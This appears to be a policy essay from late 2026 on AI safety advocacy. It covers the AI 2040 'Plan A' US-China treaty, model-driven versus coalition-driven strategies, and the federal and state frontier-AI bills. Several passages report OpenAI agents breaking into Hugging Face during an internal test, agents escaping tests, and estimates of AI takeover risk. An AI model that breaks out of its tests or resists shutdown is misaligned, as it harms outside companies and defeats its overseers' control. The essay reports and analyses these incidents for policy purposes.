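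Even if governments adopt Plan A, the deal has a roughly 48 percent risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the estimates can be combined, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it intact for ten years is about 9 percent using Kokotajlo's estimate of adoption (0.18 × 0.52) and under 2 percent using the lowest estimate (0.03 × 0.52). Kokotajlo also thinks Plan A would carry roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he recommends it because the alternatives look worse.

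### What the scenario leaves untested

Dave Friedman credits the writers for publishing such low odds, but he thinks the odds expose the flaw in a stress test that assumes the political change it needs.

Friedman mainly argues that even if America and China both fear losing control of AI, they must still bargain over who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can reveal cheating but can't produce terms that both governments would sign. Friedman also finds the American side of the story too easy. In it, the president quickly takes charge of private laboratories, although Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims and a formal treaty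 needs the Senate's consent.

The scenario does test part of the plan, because the team tried to make China act in its own interests, and the plan could have failed there even with a cooperative America. But a real American government would change the plan before adopting it. If the Senate insisted on keeping the newest algorithms secret, China would gain less from the deal and have less reason to cooperate. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* also points out that the team expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies but doesn't explore it, because the scenario assumes that America acts well. An American legislator would probably want to read about that opposition more than anything else in the scenario.

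Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country could reverse, and would treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. Governments could start now, but this approach might take far too long if AI begins replacing the best researchers in 2027.

### Recommending a plan that governments will probably ignore

Kokotajlo told Axios, as quoted by thezvi, that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Scott Alexander gives a more specific reason in Astral Codex Ten, which is that Plan A is meant to set a minimum standard for other proposals. He writes that when a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

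This is a good reason to publish the plan, provided that people make the comparison fairly. In the scenario, a wise American government carries out Plan A, whereas most people who imagine a data centre ban probably imagine the present Congress writing it. A fair comparison would assume the same government for both policies, whether a wise one or the present one.

An analyst can publish both the best plan and a more modest one, but a lobbyist with half an hour of a senator's time may have to choose between them. Even if the lobbyist is right about which plan is best, asking for it may not be a good use of the meeting.

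### Having a plan ready for a crisis

Alexander also relies on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point will shape what follows. On this view, a plan's chance of passing today matters less than whether it is ready when a crisis improves that chance.

Covid showed how fast political limits can change. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to close most workplaces and hand out trillions of dollars, and within months they had. But each government could act alone, whereas a treaty needs two rival governments to be frightened enough at the same time.

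The early attempt to control nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. In 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Everyone knew what the weapons could do, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries didn't agree to limit nuclear tests until 1963. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, says the Baruch Plan wasn't hopelessly far from working, but calls the long wait for a real nuclear deal worrying.

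Kokotajlo's changing estimates also suggest that a crisis helps Plan A less than one might hope. After the Hugging Face break-in, he cut the chance of Plan D, in which companies race by default, from 30 to 20 percent, but Plan A gained only three of those ten points. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post described an alternative that might gain from public alarm, in which a president could use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies. In an election, the candidate with the simplest solution may win, which would put Plan A's ten years of mutual inspections at a disadvantage.

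A plan for AI also needs verification equipment. Dave Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of the verification work haven't started or aren't on track. If a crisis came next month, governments could adopt the text of Plan A but couldn't reliably check whether the other side was obeying it.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. They might decide that unemployment above 25 percent would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect it to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement. Choosing the event is also difficult. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs, so unemployment might not reach 25 percent until an intelligence explosion was well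 under way.

### Which parts of Plan A work alone?

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's writers and chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation. Greenblatt thinks verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go pretty far. If so, an advocate who asks for the whole plan could still do some good by getting part of it, though some parts are useless or harmful without the others.

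| Part of Plan A | Would it help without the rest? |
|---|---|
| Technology for verifying a deal | Yes, as preparation. One country can develop it, and the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion |
| Limits on AI research by American companies | Partly. They would slow the leaders and probably China too, but by much less than a treaty |
| Publishing all AI research | Doubtful if only America did it, since rivals could use the results and keep their own secret |
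| Many more data centres | No. Without inspections and a deterrent, they would make a later race faster |
| Letting each country destroy the other's new data centres | No. Each country would have a new way to hurt the other and no deal to protect |
| A cap on the number of robots | It could wait a year or two, and leaving it out would make the first deal easier to negotiate |

Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, and would put domestic regulation first. The AI Futures Project's list of smaller measures includes requiring companies to use at least 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, which leaves at most 20 percent for research. If a company now uses 60 percent for research, the rule would cut its research compute to a third. The team estimates in its *Plan A* post on further research that a tenfold cut would make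 an intelligence explosion six times slower. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, the rule would make it about 2.4 times slower. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rougher figure of three times slower for a tenfold cut, which implies about 1.7 times slower under the rule. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take 20 to 28 months. That delay would be useful, but far shorter than the decade that Plan A is supposed to gain.

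The data centres are the most dangerous part of Plan A to adopt alone. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* reports Thomas Larsen's view that building them makes sense only if rapid growth has large benefits, inspections are reliable and the deterrent works. A government that wanted growth might build the data centres and drop the deterrent, which could leave the world worse off than if no one had proposed the plan.

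Privacy protections are also easy to drop. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read most of what people ask AI, and predicts that the plan's limited protections wouldn't survive. In the discussion below it, one of the plan's writers answered that Plan A would still work with much more private use of AI and without its ban on releasing advanced models. That makes it easier to negotiate with people who care about privacy, but it also confirms that a government could remove the protections and still run the rest of the plan. Advocates who settle for a partial version should decide beforehand which parts they would oppose if Congress offered them without the rest.

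### Is political will the bottleneck?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that governments already know enough to act but mostly don't believe there is a problem. Its best example is DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences fairly cheaply, and even the American AI Action Plan mentions screening, but the government still doesn't require it. The post also counts 40 members of Congress, or 7 percent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them. The number discussing it has doubled roughly every five and a half months, a rate that would bring it to half of Congress in about 15 months, although discussing a danger is much easier than voting to restrict an industry.

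The post uses Greenblatt's estimates to show how much political will might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Under Plan D, where perhaps ten people in each company work to put safety measures in place, Greenblatt put the risk at about 45 percent. Under Plan A, where governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down, the estimate was about 7 percent. The difference is 38 percentage points, or about 84 percent of the risk under Plan D.

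These numbers probably overstate the benefit of political will. The post adds that Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction. The difference between the two conditional estimates also reflects more than the effect of adding political will to today's world, because a world in which America and China sign such a treaty probably has more competent governments or clearer warnings, and either would reduce the risk without the treaty. Part of the benefit also depends on researchers using the extra time to do the research.

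Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that advocates should ask for Plan A. If Plan A lowers the risk by 38 points, then raising its chance of adoption by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.38 of a point. Suppose a modest domestic law would lower the risk by only 3 points, but a year of lobbying would raise its chance of passing from 30 to 50 percent. That year of lobbying would lower the overall risk by 0.6 of a point. An advocate should therefore prefer the modest law unless the same lobbying would raise Plan A's chance by more than about 1.6 points. If Plan A lowers the risk by only 20 points, that threshold rises to 3 points.

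This calculation depends on how much an advocate can change Plan A's odds, which nobody has measured. The fact that those odds are low doesn't count against the plan. The two goals may also help each other, since Kokotajlo thinks China is more likely to agree to a deal if America has already started regulating its own companies.

The AI Futures Project's own post on further research is good evidence that policies are still missing. In it, the team asks for a regulator that industry couldn't capture, better evidence on how often international agreements fail, and versions of Plan A that would be much easier to pass. The team also says it knows much more about AI than about politics.

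*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a more basic omission in Plan A, which has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees. The post argues that neither country would let its rival cripple its economy without first knowing how they would settle disputes by lesser means. One of the plan's writers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo and invited critics to suggest a better one. That may be true, but the plan can't take effect unless both governments are willing to sign it.

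DNA screening mostly needs votes. The treaty also needs several important clauses that nobody has written, so the support of every member of Congress would not be enough.

### How much does the audience need to understand?

Suppose a senator opposes data centres because they raise electricity bills. A safety group could use that opposition to win support for restricting AI, but the senator would have no reason to prefer a limit on training to a rule that makes AI companies pay for their own power. Once the bills came down, the senator's support would probably disappear. Anyone who wants governments to accept years of slower growth and foreign inspectors needs allies who understand why. The CeSIA post adds that officials must enforce a law after it passes, and are unlikely to impose serious penalties over a danger they don't believe in.

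There is a case for explaining the real danger from the start, but doing so takes a long time. The post cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which volunteers have personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. A ten-minute conversation moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Even if the effects added up perfectly, an average voter would need about a dozen conversations to move by one standard deviation. Ministers may respond differently from voters, but they have less time and more people trying to persuade them. The post concludes that advocates should repeat the message, ideally through several independent people. A reader could reasonably conclude instead that starting from what the minister already cares about is quicker.

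Kokotajlo's team wrote about a race between the United States and China because policymakers in Washington already thought in those terms, and it wanted to show them a way out. Richard Ngo objected that this reinforces a harmful story. He would challenge the idea of a race more directly, because he thinks nobody wins a race to build something they then lose control of. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. Mowshowitz disagrees with Ngo because he thinks readers in Washington would dismiss a scenario in which the two countries didn't distrust each other.

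Starting from an audience's beliefs can change what an advocate recommends. The scenario's framing, that America can't slow down until China does, implies that domestic regulation has to wait for the treaty. Kokotajlo now regrets that part.

How much an advocate explains about catastrophic risk should depend on the measure. The CeSIA post accepts that an advocate needn't be completely blunt in a first meeting if the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding that risk. Incident reporting makes sense without that understanding, but a halt to frontier training would look absurd as a response to any smaller danger.

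### Looking as though one wants power

An honest explanation can still make people suspicious. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo, then at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking". Ngo meant that it tends to increase its own power, for example by raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who share its worries for jobs and grants. The community's motives may be good, but outsiders can't check them. Its behaviour looks the same as that of people who want power for its own sake, so outsiders resist it.

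Ngo thinks this gets worse when people believe it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well, because they will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When that provokes resistance, they become more worried and try to gain more control. Ngo recommends work that outsiders can more easily see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any one group from gaining too much power. Ngo also cares more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they are already worried about AI, because competent people will respond as the evidence improves.

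The reaction to Plan A supports the warning. The writers tried hard to spread power among companies and countries. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of them was sad that many critics had assumed the opposite, but admitted that earlier proposals from AI safety people gave the stereotype some basis. The suspicion also has some basis in Plan A itself, which would let governments see and shut down much of the world's computing. Someone could object to that while trusting the writers completely.

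A later comment on Ngo's essay argues that it underestimated polarisation. As more voters care about AI, the parties will probably take opposite sides, however cooperative the safety groups are. If so, modesty won't keep AI out of party politics, though it might still affect which politicians will meet an advocate.

### Choosing an argument and hiding a reason

Everyone who argues for a policy chooses which reasons to mention. If an audit rule would protect children as well as reduce the risk of losing control of AI, a safety group can talk about children to a senator who cares about them, as in any ordinary persuasion. This becomes misleading if the rule would do little for children, or if the senator would withdraw support after learning what else the group hoped the rule would do.

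The head of CeSIA describes a borderline case. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for international red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but didn't name one, not even cyberattacks, because some groups feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The joint submission contained nothing false, but officials could have agreed with all of it without learning what the groups wanted to prohibit.

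Alexander says the AI Futures Project moved its ideas about space, including auctions for galaxies, out of the main text because they might seem too weird to policymakers in Washington. The ideas are still in the epilogue and a supplement, and a decision about tracking chips in 2027 hardly depends on them.

Leaving out what happens to governments would be more serious. Around 2040 in the scenario, once people are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The team has published this too. But a senator who wants to slow AI down may be appalled by where the plan leads, so an advocate asking for the senator's vote on the treaty should disclose it. The advocate can add that the slowdown would be useful even if nobody ever handed control to AI.

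Concealment can win more support than candour for a while. Suppose an advocate who explains everything persuades 40 percent of officials, and one who hides the unpopular reasons persuades 50 percent. After each meeting there is a 5 percent chance that someone exposes the second advocate, who persuades only 10 percent of officials in later meetings. After ten meetings, the second advocate has persuaded 4.2 officials on average and the first has persuaded 4. After twenty, the second has persuaded 7.1 and the first 8.

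Short timelines make concealment more tempting, because someone who expects superintelligence next year may think there is time for only ten meetings. But a senator who feels deceived by one safety group will probably be warier of other groups too, including those that had explained everything.

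## Which risks gain attention under each approach?

Even advocates who hide nothing have to choose which danger to raise first, because they may not have time to raise the others. Those who work from a forecast will usually begin with the most harmful outcome in it, while those who need allies will begin with what the allies already care about.

The table compares three approaches: a fast-takeoff model, like the one behind *AI 2027* and Plan A; Narayanan and Kapoor's model of AI as a normal technology; and a broad coalition, like the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It shows which risks each approach is likely to draw attention to, though individual advocates will differ.

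| Risk | Fast-takeoff model | Normal-technology model | Broad coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes. Developers can't check systems that improve this fast | Partly. Audits and limits on access should usually be enough | Partly. Members all dislike the idea but picture different things |
| Secret automation of AI research | Yes. This is how the takeoff starts | A little. It is worth watching for but unlikely to cause an explosion | Rarely. Nobody outside the company sees a victim |
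| Concentration of power | Yes. Whoever controls a superintelligence could become a dictator | Yes. A few companies could control something everyone needs | Yes, but members disagree about the remedy |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Partly. It matters, but a takeover would be worse | Yes. The main remedy is better defence | Cyberattacks yes, because they have victims. Engineered diseases less so |
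| Job loss | Partly. AI could take nearly every job, but people might lose control of it at about the same time | Yes, but over decades, which gives people time to adapt | Yes. Unions exist to deal with it |
| Harm to children | No. Chatbots for teenagers don't affect the takeoff | Partly. Regulators can treat a harmful chatbot like other unsafe products | Yes. Parents in both parties care about it |
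| Data-centre costs | No. Data centres matter as places to count chips | Partly. They are an ordinary cost of new infrastructure | Yes. People nearby blame them for higher electricity bills |

### What people leave out when they work from a model

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that there are many reasons to slow AI down, but they focus on minimising existential risk. That limit is sensible for one essay, but it becomes a problem when people use it to rank everything a government might do.

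Suppose an analyst ranks three rules by how much they lower a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Audits lower it to 18 percent, a register of data centres lowers it to 19.9 percent, and a rule on children's chatbots leaves it at 20 percent. The chatbot rule ranks last no matter how many suicides it would prevent. An analyst who believes the 20 percent estimate may be right to work on audits first. But a legislature can pass more than one law, and the chatbot rule's lack of effect on takeover risk is no reason to vote against it.

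Narayanan and Kapoor mostly track how quickly people and firms adopt AI. If a company used AI to triple the pace of its own research and released nothing for six months, the adoption figures would barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, and agreed with the AI 2027 team that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but a reader who knew only their forecast might not see why. The forecast also gives people less reason to plan for the possibility that a profession disappears in two years.

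A cost that someone leaves out of a model may later hinder their plan. Under Plan A, for example, China would build huge data centres in Canada. Canadians living nearby may object to the effect on their electricity bills, as many Americans already do.

### What coalitions leave out

Coalitions tend to neglect risks that nobody has organised around. A future engineered pandemic could kill almost anyone, so no group has a special reason to campaign against it. People harmed by a company's secret research would not know about it in time to campaign.

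Sometimes a risk gains an unexpected constituency. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a direct response to the statement. Under the act, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors. Few outsiders could have started this campaign, because few can see the research.

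Coalitions also neglect risks that people find hard to imagine. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that stories about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and extinction, unlike losing a job, isn't connected to anything in their own lives.

Suppose an AI system's output doubles every four months, from 1 unit to 2 in the first four. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining 1 unit every four months expects 4 units after a year and 7 after two years. The actual figures would be 8 and 64, which are two times and about nine times as high. A warning that sounds only slightly exaggerated now may therefore turn out to be far too mild.

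Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and report that people become more concerned about AI when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is about extinction. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State, so they know a lot about persuasion but also have a professional interest in the answer. They published in November 2025, and loss of control may be easier to picture now that there have been news reports of AI agents breaking into companies.

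A coalition may also drop a risk because the remedy would hurt one of its members. Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the state's House approved it unanimously, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that the companies didn't expect the law to be onerous. In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Liccardo did not mention a limit on how much computing power a company may use for research. Such a limit would burden the developers far more, so a coalition that wants to keep them has a reason not to bring it up.

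The problem remains even without the companies. A construction union might lose work if a state banned data centres, and a rule meant to stop terrorists from downloading AI models might hurt programmers who share theirs freely.

People with each of the three starting points worry about concentration of power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal that would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get Congress's permission to operate. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. It would also have to recognise unions and give a union representative a seat on its board. Unions would gain a lot. A conservative who fears big technology companies may fear letting Congress decide which of them can exist even more. From Plan A's perspective, dividing power might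 be appealing, but the proposal might seem to do little about a company whose own AI was out of control.

An organiser can sometimes help a neglected risk by attaching it to a popular cause. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large AI developers to publish plans for protecting children, along with plans for dealing with catastrophic risks similar to those California's SB 53 requires. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies in which 89 percent of Trump voters and 95 percent of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth. The question was an easy one, since few people would choose an industry's growth over children. The White House opposed the bill even though a Republican had sponsored it in a very Republican state.

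### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

Critics of AI safety groups often argue that when one risk gains attention, another loses it. They say warnings about extinction distract the public from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some people headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about either its immediate harms or its benefits. Then they measured how worried people were about each kind of risk. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI risks, the catastrophic headlines should have raised concern about catastrophe and lowered concern about the other risks.

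People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objects to Hoes calling extinction fears "sci-fi doom" but points out that any bias this reveals would run against the result. That makes the finding more credible, because someone who dismissed such fears would have been more likely to look for evidence that the fears did damage.

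The experiments are good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction directly makes people care less about other harms. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people have to choose. A survey respondent can report being very worried about both discrimination and extinction, but someone with $50 to donate or one evening free for a campaign meeting can't give all of it to both. A few headlines in a survey also have much less influence than months of news coverage. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

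Legislators' time is more strictly limited, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. Even so, one AI risk can gain time without other AI risks losing any. Suppose Congress spends four hearing days a year on AI, one of them on loss of control. Public alarm then raises the total to ten days, five of them on loss of control. Other AI risks now get five days instead of three, although their share has fallen from three-quarters to half. The six extra days must replace other hearings, but those may be hearings on farming or transport.

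Public surveys can't show whether that happens. A researcher would have to compare committee calendars, staff assignments and votes before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk, preferably in several legislatures.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the House had only the week of 14 September to act before leaving until after the elections. On 16 September, it passed a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. The next day, Liccardo complained of not having seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. These events don't show that electricity bills crowded out safety. The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier-safety bill, hadn't had a hearing, so the House could hardly have voted on it that week, and a bill that nearly everyone supports takes very little time.

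Committees compete for control as well as time. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Currently, a hearing on children's chatbots in one committee needn't displace a hearing on cyberattacks in another. A single panel would make the risks compete more directly, though it might also make a bill covering several of them easier to pass.

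### What the public, voters and lawmakers act on

People can use opinion polls to support things they have no power to bring about. Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of the public's potential worries about AI. Yet Hashim and colleagues describe a poll, commissioned by Transformer for its series on the 2028 election, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. As with the earlier poll on prohibiting superintelligence, many of those voters may have reasons other than fear of extinction.

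Most of the binding decisions voters could make about AI in November 2026 concerned data centres. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

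This result was unusually clear, but it doesn't show that Americans care more about data centres than about losing control of AI. The ballots left out most of the risks in the table because a town can refuse planning permission but can't hold a useful vote on how OpenAI trains its next model. Some people who voted against a data centre may have wanted to slow AI down in the only way available to them.

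Members of Congress have quickly supported action on the same subject. The House passed the September bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3. It would tell state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains, a state would only have to consider the rule, and Senate Democrats still blocked the bill. The House vote was nearly unanimous partly because the bill required so little. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a wider energy-permitting bill that would also protect households from data centres' costs.

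State legislatures deal with a wider range of harms. California's legislature sent the governor thirty AI bills at the end of its 2026 session. According to AI Central's *A Look At The Facts*, they included limits on employers' use of AI to monitor workers, safety rules for children's chatbots, privacy for students, rules on deepfakes and a register of AI auditors. All but the last are roughly what one would expect from a coalition of unions, parents and civil rights groups.

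Counting bills by subject can mislead, though. A legislature can divide the harms from chatbots and deepfakes into a dozen narrow bills, whereas one bill on frontier models may cover every catastrophic risk. If all of them passed, the count would be 12 to 1, regardless of each bill's importance. Bills also differ enormously in strength. The Illinois law on audits and a resolution praising AI literacy would each count as one.

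California may soon regulate frontier AI much more heavily. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, that the next governor has promised to pursue. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the computing power a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research. Wiblin says that about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the recent incidents. That is strong support for testing, but limiting research computing is a different and much less familiar idea.

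### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier-safety bills and a ban on superintelligence, none of which had become law. The frontier bills are similar in outline. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government stop a dangerous model. The individual provisions give a better idea of which world model each one depends on.

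| Provision | Proposal | Who might want it without expecting a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | Almost anyone who wants to know how AI fails |
| Outside evaluation | FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE AI | Customers, insurers and consumer groups |
| Government approval before every release | MONITOR | People worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Liability when a model harms outsiders in ways nobody intended | SAFE AI | Any company that an AI agent might break into |
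| Tests before a company uses a model internally | SAFE AI | Few people before 2026, but more since AI agents escaped from tests |
| Disclosure and audits of AI that builds AI | Revised FRONTIER | Some of the companies' own employees, but few others |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI | Perhaps unions that fear sudden job losses |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | People who object to it on moral or religious grounds |

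Most of the rows at the top don't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach permanent. Someone worried about criminals downloading or renting a dangerous model could support it, but someone who expects a fast takeoff would find it incomplete, because in that scenario the most dangerous work happens inside the company before it applies for approval.

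Support for testing models before internal use has probably changed more than support for any other provision. People who expect a fast takeoff have always had a reason to want it. Narayanan and Kapoor think harm depends mostly on how people deploy AI, which gave them less reason to inspect a model that nobody outside the company could use. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype, so the owner of a software company can now want inspections inside OpenAI without having any opinion about superintelligence.

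The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act are much harder to justify without a fast takeoff. Under the Act, CAISI could make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing their models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. If AI spreads over decades anyway, such limits would delay useful products to gain time that society already has, but they may be the most important provision in any of these bills if AI research is about to escape human control.

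The sponsors gave broader reasons in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, cited threats to infrastructure and national security, and models that hack other companies. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the bill's only Republican backer, said developers should show they have done their homework and states should be free to set their own safeguards. None of the three sponsors mentioned automated AI research in the announcement. They weren't hiding it, since they had published the outline, but a supporter who read only their statements could miss the provision that matters most to people who expect a fast takeoff.

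Like the June draft, the bill has a timetable that fits a forecast of slower AI progress. The Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Wiblin thinks AI could be doing nearly all the work of building its successors as early as the summer of 2027, and wants rules in place within three to six months, or nine at most. If his forecast is right, the emergency power might be the only part of the law to take effect in time.

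According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would set no binding federal safety standards. This approach may be a reasonable compromise between people who disagree about forecasts of recursive self-improvement. Sceptics give up little by accepting audits, which might turn up evidence that changes their minds. People who already believe the forecasts will object that audits don't slow development.

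Even a developer may accept a limit on its research if its rivals must obey it too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposes a pause and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A coalition that included Anthropic might therefore support slowing development, but would probably lose the company if it called for a halt.

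Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any of this. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or dominate people. According to AI Central, the ban would also cover systems that can subvert a shutdown command. The act would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety standards, and individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years.

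The bill's ban depends heavily on a model in which superintelligence is both possible and too dangerous to permit. The Future of Life Institute's Statement also attracted people with other reasons, but the bill had no cosponsors or endorsing organisations when its sponsors announced it. The bill's ban would be permanent, unlike the Statement's prohibition. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who shares the sponsors' fears, rejected the ban as too broad and asked for a regulated pause.

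The definition may matter more than the lack of support. AI Central notes that several laboratories say they are close to building such systems or have already built them, so the pause would start as soon as the bill passed. In November 2026, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would reflect the fast-takeoff argument more than the general fear of machines smarter than people. It might also attract fewer allies, since few people have heard of recursive self-improvement.

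### Did the incidents matter more than either method?

The bills' sponsors talk about break-ins much more than about forecasts or alliances. This suggests that the AI incidents of 2026 did what years of scenarios and open letters had failed to do, and the dates support part of that conclusion.

Bullock dates a remarkable shift in Washington's policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and says Trump administration officials changed the most. Mythos hadn't attacked anyone at that point. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 July the White House was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator.

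Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, 21 July. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models that same day, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later. Lawmakers rarely write a whole bill that fast, and the FRONTIER Act came largely from a draft published in June. The incident probably affected when lawmakers introduced the bills, how much coverage the bills got and a few of their provisions, but much of the text must have existed already.

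In some cases, the influence of incidents is clearer. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents, and cited Hugging Face as the reason. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, recalled hearing for years about an existential threat from AI and described rogue agents as an early sign of it. The MONITOR Act followed in December. Someone in Schiff's position had already heard the argument, but the incidents made it easier to believe and much easier to explain to colleagues.

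So incidents seem to have done more than either method to get legislators' attention, while people who had worked from a model or built a coalition had more influence on what legislators then proposed. For example, the proposed limit on the growth of capabilities came from people who were already worried about automated AI research, and nothing about a break-in implies such a limit. The alliance against preemption had a lot to do with why all three frontier bills would leave stronger state laws alone, which a break-in doesn't explain either.

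Attention to an incident can also lead to a law that doesn't fit that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The act might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

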